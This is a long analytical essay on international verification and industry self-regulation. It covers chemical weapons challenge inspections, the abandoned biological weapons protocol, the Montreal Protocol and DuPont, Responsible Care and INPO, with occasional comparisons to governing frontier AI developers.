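Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but the convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected country gets 12 hours' notice and cannot legally refuse. Wasil and colleagues explain that the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, so the accused government's allies would need broad support to block it. Under the rules reproduced by FAS, nationals of the accusing and accused states cannot serve on the inspection team.

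Managed access applies here too. The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter, though they can watch the exits in the meantime. The inspection can then last 84 hours. If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Even so, governments have suspected violations. The United States, Israel and several Western allies believe that Iran has long had an illegal chemical weapons programme, and Washington was already accusing Iran more than 20 years ago (Stricker, 2026, *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under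 the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines another possible case, prompted by the 2018 attack on Douma that killed about 43 people.

Requesting a challenge inspection is risky for the accuser. The accused state may clean up the site before inspectors arrive, and a clean result would then appear to clear it. The accuser could also expose an intelligence source by explaining its suspicion, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. States have preferred to ask for specially arranged missions, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The longer challenge inspections go unused, the more provocative the first request will seem.

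Syria shows how much a declaration can leave out. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but the OPCW kept finding gaps in its account. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors obtained evidence that his government had deliberately hidden parts of the programme. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding issues and believed that more than 100 locations might have been involved. Unlike the nuclear agreement with Iraq, the convention gave inspectors strong powers, but no member was willing to invoke the strongest.

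### The exceptions Congress wrote into American law

The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law until October 1998. Inspectors first visited American industrial plants only in 2000. In the meantime, European and Japanese governments complained that their companies were being inspected while American competitors were not.

The law Congress eventually passed let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security interests. The convention gives no such right and expressly forbids refusing a challenge inspection. Congress also prohibited inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Senators had already demanded this when they approved the convention, because a sample could reveal more about a company's process than the inspectors needed to know.

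No president is publicly known to have used the power to refuse. The ban on exporting samples has had little effect on routine work, since inspectors usually rely on records and what they can see. The OPCW planned only six sampling missions for 2025, and it can analyse samples with portable equipment or use approved laboratories inside the United States. The ban would matter much more if an American site were under serious suspicion, because other governments would have less reason to trust a result that came only from the country under investigation. In cases from Ukraine, OPCW officials chose two laboratories to test the same samples independently.

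Arms control specialists warned in the 1990s that other states would copy the exceptions. They usually cite India, whose implementing law also restricts the removal of samples. Widespread imitation did not happen, and there is little evidence that the presidential veto spread. A more common weakness is the lack of a complete law. In November 2025, 62 of the convention's 193 members had only partial legislation or none.

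The exceptions still undermined the American position, because the United States had spent years demanding access to Soviet sites and now kept a right to close its own. It could hardly object if another state did the same. This loophole served the government more than the industry, because the president can refuse an inspection to protect national security, but not to protect a company's secrets.

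### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Its negotiators left out inspections, partly because Western governments thought that the ban could not be verified and that the weapons had limited military value. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. Since 1987 members have been asked to send annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but many do not, and nobody checks the reports.

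The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Its Biopreparat organisation employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons, according to Wasil and colleagues. Western governments learned the extent of the programme from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

These revelations, together with Iraq's germ weapons, created pressure for inspections. A group of government experts known as VEREX studied possible methods from 1992 to 1993. The Ad Hoc Group, which was open to all members, began negotiating a protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put together a complete draft.

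Under this draft, governments would have declared their main biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. To encourage accurate declarations, a new agency would have visited randomly selected declared sites, with two weeks' notice and for no more than two days. The host would have decided what the visitors could see. Separate, more demanding investigations would have dealt with suspected violations. The draft borrowed heavily from the chemical convention and had its own confidentiality article and annex.

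### What the drug companies feared

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, had supported the chemical convention a few years earlier. It could also accept a biological inspection to investigate a specific suspicion, if the new agency's executive council first voted in favour. It objected above all to routine and random visits to companies that nobody had accused of anything.

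The drug industry's central worry was trade secrets. A new drug could take more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and much of the value of a biological process lies in details that a company never patents, such as the strain of microbe and the mixture it grows on. A thief who steals a few living cells can also grow as many more as he wants, which he could not do with a stolen industrial chemical.

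PhRMA also feared for its members' reputations. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, so visitors might see nothing illegal and still leave with suspicions. An early example came in 1994, when the United States, under an agreement with Britain and Russia, let Russian officials visit sites that included Pfizer plants. One plant was in Indiana, on a site where the US Army had prepared to make germ weapons during the Second World War. The visits left Pfizer unhappy, by most accounts, and strengthened American drug makers' resistance to inspections.

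Britain, Canada, Australia and other governments tested the risk by holding trial visits at vaccine plants, drug factories and laboratories, and reported their results to the negotiators. They usually found that managed access worked. Hosts could cover equipment, withhold the identity of a strain or show only part of a record, and the visitors could still check whether a declaration made sense.

The trials weakened PhRMA's case but did not settle it, because the hosts had volunteered, the mock inspectors were usually colleagues or allies, and a leak could go unnoticed, as in nuclear inspections. American companies, which objected most strongly, contributed little to the evidence. However, drug makers already admitted foreign inspectors when they wanted to sell medicines abroad, and European regulators visited American factories. These regulators saw far more than the protocol's visitors would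 have, but their approval gave companies access to a market.

### Why the American government said no

Ambassador Donald Mahley announced the rejection in Geneva on 25 July 2001. He argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats, because it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". He also argued that it would endanger national security information and companies' secrets. Officials worried that some states would use the protocol to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment.

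The argument that inspections could not verify compliance had substance. A weapons programme needs only a small starting culture, which can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and staff can clean the equipment before visitors arrive. Supporters of the protocol replied that random visits would have made false declarations riskier and given investigators a starting point, though they were never meant to prove a country innocent. Rejecting the protocol, they argued, left investigators with nothing.

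The government also had secrets. On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed several classified biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Pentagon also planned to make a more potent form of anthrax. Officials described the projects as defensive and legal, but some arms control lawyers doubted that the convention allowed a country to build a bomblet for any purpose. Declarations and visits would have made such work harder to keep secret, and American negotiators had already tried to limit what the protocol required governments to say about biodefence.

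The drug industry seems to have been only partly responsible for the American rejection. Wasil and colleagues attribute it in one part of their paper to concern about proprietary information and in another to doubts about verification, and the record fits a combination of the two better. PhRMA's views carried weight in Washington throughout the 1990s, particularly at the Commerce Department, and American diplomats worked to make the visits rarer and less intrusive. By 2001 the draft gave the industry much of what it wanted, including the host's control over access, but the government still rejected it.

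If PhRMA had endorsed the text, Mahley would have lost only one of his arguments against it. The new George W. Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral treaties in general, and US agencies had disagreed about the protocol under Bill Clinton. Russia, China and Iran had serious objections to parts of the draft too. The drug industry probably did more to weaken the protocol than to kill it. Its demands helped to limit the visits, which the US government then dismissed as too limited to work.

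### Why the two industries chose differently

American chemical companies were no more public-spirited than drug companies, but they stood to lose trade if their government stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty. Drug companies faced no comparable commercial loss from the biological protocol. The chemical negotiations also lasted long enough for firms to test inspections at their own plants and change the rules. Drug companies joined the biological talks later and mostly tried to narrow the proposals.

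Inspection was also more useful for chemical weapons than for biological ones. A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes a plant purchased with the tonnes it used, and a large discrepancy is significant. Biological inspectors have no comparable calculation, so a company could reasonably ask why it should risk its secrets for such weak evidence. PhRMA's endorsement of the chemical convention suggests that its members were weighing the risk to their secrets against the value of the evidence, and had no fixed objection to foreign inspectors.

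Like the drug companies, frontier AI developers have secrets that are easy to copy, and no treaty would restrict their trade if their government refused inspections. But AI developers can repeat a test in front of an outsider, and a failed test gives clearer evidence than a clean fermenter does.

### The convention since 2001

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the group never returned to the protocol. The convention's members have since held regular meetings and, in 2006, created a support unit with three full-time staff. In 2022 they set up a working group to consider how to strengthen the convention, including through verification. The group was meant to finish by the end of 2025, if possible. Members nearly agreed on a package of proposals in December 2024, but it failed because decisions required consensus.

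President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how it would work. In 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate and no binding verification protocol. Its members are due to hold their next full review by the end of 2027.

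## The ozone treaties: how a convention without limits became a phase-out

In March 1985 governments adopted a treaty to protect the ozone layer that set no limit on any chemical. By November 1992 they had agreed that industrialised countries would stop making the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1996. This is a clear example of a weak international agreement becoming strict without inspectors like those who visit nuclear and chemical plants.

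The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards, because they were cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. That stability also lets CFCs survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where they release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

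The first limits on CFCs were national and cost little. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries banned CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, when pump sprays could already do the same job. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses, but American industry blocked them, as Dugoua (2021) recounts in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*.

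### From Vienna to Copenhagen

Under *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, adopted on 22 March 1985, members promised to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, without specifying any. They also agreed to cooperate on research, exchange information and meet regularly, and they could add further treaties, called protocols, under the convention. The convention took effect only in September 1988, a year after governments signed its first protocol.

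The talks became more urgent after British scientists discovered, also in the spring of 1985, that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers did not yet know whether CFCs were responsible, but the image of a "hole" alarmed the public. Even so, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents in his own administration. In Europe, Britain, the leading opponent of limits, gave up the presidency of the European Community, and Germany, Denmark and Belgium took over the negotiations.

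Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original text, HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Members had to freeze their use of the CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it in two steps. But producers could exceed the limits by 10 to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries, and a state with a CFC plant already under construction could finish it and add its output to the baseline. The final cut would take effect unless members voted to cancel it by a two-thirds majority that accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

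The table gives the deadlines for industrialised countries. Those for London and Copenhagen come from Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

| Agreement | Target for the main CFCs | Deadline | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limit | None | No limits |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 level | Mid-1989 | Halons frozen at 1986 level from 1992 |
| | 20% cut | Mid-1993 | |
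| | 50% cut | Mid-1998 | |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut | 1995 | Methyl chloroform added; non-binding aim of ending HCFCs by 2040 |
| | Complete phase-out | 2000 | |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out | 1996 | Halons by 1994; methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride by 1996; HCFCs by 2020, with some air conditioning until 2030 |

HCFCs are close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, and producers promoted them as temporary replacements. Producers also developed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists ten articles in the current treaty that limit different groups of chemicals, the last of them on HFCs. Members eventually restricted both of the industry's main replacements.

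### The clauses that made strengthening possible

The Montreal Protocol required its members to review its limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, after appointing panels of experts to report on the science, the technology and the costs. The first technology panel reported in 1989 that countries could cut the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. The second, in 1991, thought countries could eliminate virtually all use between 1995 and 1997. These forecasts closely match the deadlines governments chose in London and Copenhagen. Some panel members came from industry, which gave companies influence over what governments considered possible but also made it harder for companies to dismiss the findings.

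Governments could then act on a report quickly, through a procedure called adjustment. Members had to try for consensus on a new limit. If they failed, two-thirds of those voting could adopt it, as long as they represented at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limit took effect six months after official notice and bound every member, including those that had voted against it, without national parliaments having to ratify again. Adding a new chemical took longer, because it required an amendment that each state had to ratify. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, need consensus for their reforms.

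Adjustment worked partly because the limits were numbers. Each member multiplied its tonnes of each chemical by a factor for the damage that the chemical does to ozone, added up the results and then calculated:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that produced 100 units, imported 10 and exported 30 counted as consuming 80. To tighten the treaty, members only had to lower the permitted figure or set an earlier date for it.

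From 1993, a country could no longer deduct exports to countries outside the treaty when calculating its consumption. If 20 of those 30 exported units went to non-members, its official consumption rose from 80 to 100. This was one of several trade measures meant to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also had to consider restricting goods made with CFCs, which could include electronics. A non-member could escape the import restrictions without joining if it met the same limits and supplied its data.

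Poorer countries needed a further reason to join. They argued that industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. The 1987 text gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but only a general promise of help. In London, industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund to pay for the change and promised access to the new technology, though governments refused to force companies to license it.

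India, which had planned to expand its CFC industry, joined in 1992. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes the decision to India's shrinking export market and the promised payments. Because both applied at once, it is unclear from India's case which mattered more. The economist Barrett considers weak enforcement a central failing of the Kyoto climate treaty, which had no comparable trade measures.

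To verify compliance, the Montreal Protocol relied on each state to report its production, imports and exports annually, and the 1987 text provided for no inspections. But scientists can measure CFCs in the air, as the British scientist James Lovelock did in the early 1970s, which gives a check on the total that is independent of governments' reports. Such measurements have since raised suspicions of new production in breach of the protocol.

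### DuPont's path from opposition to phase-out

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop if credible research showed that they were a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence and warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an association of producers and users, to oppose the limits.

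DuPont spent about $70 million in the late 1970s looking for substitutes for CFCs. It ended most of this work around 1981 because the substitutes it had found were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. The new Reagan administration was hostile to regulation, and scientists had temporarily lowered their estimates of future ozone loss.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence again. CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown enough to outweigh the decline in its use in spray cans, and they calculated that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to cap production. That September the company announced its support for international limits but still opposed an immediate cut. It later backed the 50%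 reduction agreed in Montreal.

In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still maintained that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel of scientists, which included McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The announcement gave no final date, but officials hoped to have replacements for refrigeration within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

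DuPont still resisted deadlines it considered too early. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. A year later, DuPont executives were encouraging the EPA to speed up the timetable, and the United States then set a deadline of the end of 1995. By 1993 DuPont was planning to stop in 1994, but the American government, worried about the cost of servicing air conditioners in 140 million cars, asked it to continue for another year.

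### Science, American rules or profit

DuPont gave science as its reason. Heckert later said the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates support part of this account, since DuPont reversed its position nine days after the panel's report. But the report did not prescribe a policy, as Falkner points out, and most companies that used CFCs continued to oppose a phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already committed itself in 1986, because customers would start looking for alternatives once they knew supplies could not grow.

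Fear of American regulation explains the 1986 decision better. When the United States banned CFCs in spray cans, European producers kept selling them for that use, and American firms lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Steed and the head of the Alliance believed strict new American rules would inevitably follow unless the industry acted first. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that those competitors would gain no advantage.

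DuPont also expected to make money. Competition and spare capacity had kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. The company expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the money and expertise to make them. It needed governments to create this market, because customers had no reason to buy an expensive replacement while CFCs were still legal. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), which contradicts the popular claim that the company acted because those patents were expiring.

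The profits were less certain than the strategy suggests. Congress taxed windfall gains from the shrinking supply of CFCs and also restricted HCFCs, while the electronics industry switched to cleaning methods that needed no DuPont chemicals. Falkner rejects a purely economic explanation of the industry's behaviour, noting that the producers had fought regulation for more than ten years and regarded the treaty as second-best.

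The explanations are compatible if they apply to different decisions. In 1986, the prospect of American rules made doing nothing risky, and DuPont could profit from international limits by selling replacements. In 1988, new scientific findings made the 50% cut politically hard to defend as sufficient. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to be wrong about the replacements.

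### Were the substitutes already there?

Some writers say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because companies had substitutes ready before they accepted limits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, wrote that American manufacturers had already begun the transition. If so, the treaty only required what companies were about to do anyway.

Dugoua tested this claim by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. She compared them with those about other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method, which builds a closer comparison from a weighted mix of the other chemicals, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

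Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, with a statistically significant increase only from 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed. Chemists had known most of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test their toxicity, work out how to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. DuPont's spending also rose gradually. The company revived its research in 1986, then spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

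The study is good evidence that firms did not have a hidden stock of inventions, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the new research. The ozone findings of March 1988 and the threat of stricter national laws came at almost the same time as the treaty, and comparison with other chemicals cannot separate their effects from the treaty's. Dugoua did test whether consumer pressure explained the rise in patents, and found a similar rise for substitutes that were not used in consumer goods.

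The claim about ready substitutes is also partly true. Dugoua (2023) notes in a later version of the paper that companies could make large early cuts by recycling CFCs and using them more efficiently. She attributes the later, stricter limits to the first ones, which were modest enough for governments to accept but binding enough to make companies look for alternatives. The companies' research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, so governments could then agree to them.

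Companies that used CFCs sometimes moved away from them faster than the companies that made them. Electronics manufacturers had insisted that they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required such solvents in its contracts. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and the chemical firm Petroferm announced a cleaner derived from natural ingredients, and other manufacturers redesigned their processes so that boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

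The producers' readiness still influenced how quickly the treaty moved. Before the London meeting, the German company Hoechst was prepared to stop by 1995, and the European Community proposed a deadline of 1997. DuPont doubted it could meet that date, and the United States and Japan preferred 2000, which governments agreed on.

### How AI differs from CFCs

Fewer than six large companies dominated CFC production, so DuPont's change of position affected the whole negotiation. Few companies train the most capable AI models, and a policy change by one of them could have a similar effect. A developer that expected strict rules at home might also want its foreign competitors to face the same rules, as DuPont did.

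AI has no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of CFCs, since counting chips does not show how dangerous a model is. An AI agreement could provide for regular reviews and majority votes to tighten its limits, as the Montreal Protocol did, but its members would still have to decide what to limit.

DuPont could also sell its existing customers a different coolant. An AI developer has no substitute that does the same work as a highly capable model without the same risks. Better security and testing may make its product safer, but they do not create a new market the way a ban on CFCs did. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas advanced models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

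Military interests also differ. The US armed forces wanted clean circuit boards, which another cleaning method could provide. In AI, governments want the capability itself, and a state that accepted limits might fear falling behind a rival that did not. Trade penalties would have to outweigh both that fear and the commercial cost of joining.

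## Self-regulation by American chemical and nuclear power companies

American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect their plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. No law required either programme. An insurer and a federal regulator backed the nuclear institute, but nobody outside the chemical industry enforced Responsible Care. Comparing the two helps show how much voluntary oversight depends on outside pressure.

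### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls also found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

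The CMA, the trade body that was also advising on the chemical weapons treaty at the time, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, covering emergency response, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution and customers' handling of products. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution or accidents. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could meet it by redesigning a factory or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

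Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. A CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

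In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, phoned 192 member plants of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) with nine questions about policies that the CMA's Responsible Care programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% of the plants responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the CMA introduced visits by people from other chemical companies, who did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

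### Did members pollute less?

American plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the EPA every year. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. There were only 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

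A tonne of one chemical can do far more harm than a tonne of another, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical according to how small a spill the EPA wants to hear about. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members of the programme. That alone does not count against it, since dirty companies may have the most to learn. But from 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in companies' annual changes.

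King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. One explanation they suggest is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and officials to companies outside it. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Members were therefore improving, but no faster than non-members.

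The study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to join. Companies whose plants were hard to clean up might have joined to get help, and would then have improved slowly with or without the programme. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. When King and Lenox used a model that controls for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant. However, that model estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period.

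Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticised the data on plants' output that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change to the EPA as 0.8, 8 or 80. They used annual employee numbers instead. They also tried to correct for self-selection by looking for influences that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, if local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would become cheaper for Dow as a whole, but that pressure would not directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner. Another influence they used was whether a company had belonged to the CMA before Responsible Care existed.

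An early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no significant average effect, with a likely range from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies. It found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution intensity by 15.1%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. The increase in intensity is above the earlier version's likely range.

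The result changes so much between versions that it is weak evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse. The method also assumes that Dow would not apply what it learned in New Jersey to its plant in Louisiana, which is doubtful for a company with a central engineering staff. But the two pairs of researchers used different methods, and neither found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average.

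The programme had better results on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Li and colleagues later applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The benefit may have been confined to the early years, or other companies may have caught up.

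Li and colleagues suggest that safety rules are in a company's own interest. An explosion injures the company's workers and destroys its equipment, while its neighbours suffer much of the harm from its pollution. Companies may therefore have followed the advice that saved them money and neglected the rest.

### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 the CMA, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by outside auditors. One reason was that government rules had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. The share rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Research by King and Lenox may also have contributed. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says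 that, according to a federal report, their work had a direct role in improving the programme.

Members had to complete their first audits between 2005 and 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. The auditors checked whether the company had a system for setting goals, acting on them and reviewing the results, and whether it could show progress. They did not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

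Certification appears to have made little difference. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect, although their preliminary draft had found that members' emissions fell relative to those of other companies after 2005. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants.

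Some companies may have started preparing as soon as they heard about the audits in 2002, in which case a comparison of the years before and after 2005 would miss part of the effect. A simpler explanation is that the auditors checked management systems, so a company could have excellent procedures for reducing pollution, pass its audit and still choose modest goals.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

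On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial American nuclear plant has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). By then it had about 360 staff and an annual budget of $81.6 million, mainly from members' dues. A few years later it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

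The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) calls its plant inspections evaluations. Each team includes INPO staff and experienced employees of other power companies. Before the inspection, the team studies the plant's operating data. On site, they compare what they see with standards that INPO developed with the industry, many of them stricter than the law. They also judge whether managers and staff put safety first. At the end, they brief the company's chief executive. The company receives a written report and a numerical rating, in which 1 is the best score, and INPO later checks whether the company has corrected the problems.

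INPO does not publish the reports or ratings, and members may not pass them to outsiders. Supporters of this rule argue that employees are more open about mistakes when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But people living near a plant cannot find out how INPO rates it.

INPO tells chief executives more than it tells the public. In the 1980s its president, Zack Pate, showed them every company's latest ratings, by name, at a closed meeting. An executive whose company had a poor rating then had to face colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant could ruin them too. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared danger. Rees, a political scientist, based his largely favourable account on more than 100 interviews.

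If a company ignores INPO's findings, the institute's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make the plant harder to insure, but it had never done so by 2007. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads the evaluation reports at INPO's office to look for problems that could affect a plant's insurance.

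The federal regulator, the NRC, does not routinely receive the reports, but INPO encourages companies to let NRC staff read them on site. If INPO discovers a defect that the law requires a company to report, INPO must make sure the NRC is told. King and Lenox wrote in 2000 that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown.

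### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania severely tested these arrangements. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to shut down both working reactors. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and throwing paper balls at one another, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local watchdog group. The company's managers had apparently cared more about building and starting up another plant, Limerick.

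INPO had been evaluating American plants for several years by then, but its private pressure had not fixed the problems at Peach Bottom. The shutdown did not immediately change the company's leadership, and when INPO returned in October 1987, it found the company had done little to hold its senior management accountable for conditions at the plant.

Pate then called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a major breakdown in management, according to TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. His criticism of the company soon became public. Early in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired. The NRC allowed the reactors to restart in 1989.

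INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom extended beyond the sleeping operators to the executives responsible for them, and it helped to remove those executives. But by then the reactors had been idle for months, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The case therefore shows that peers could discipline a member once the government had closed its plant, but not that they could have done so alone.

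### How much credit INPO deserves

The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

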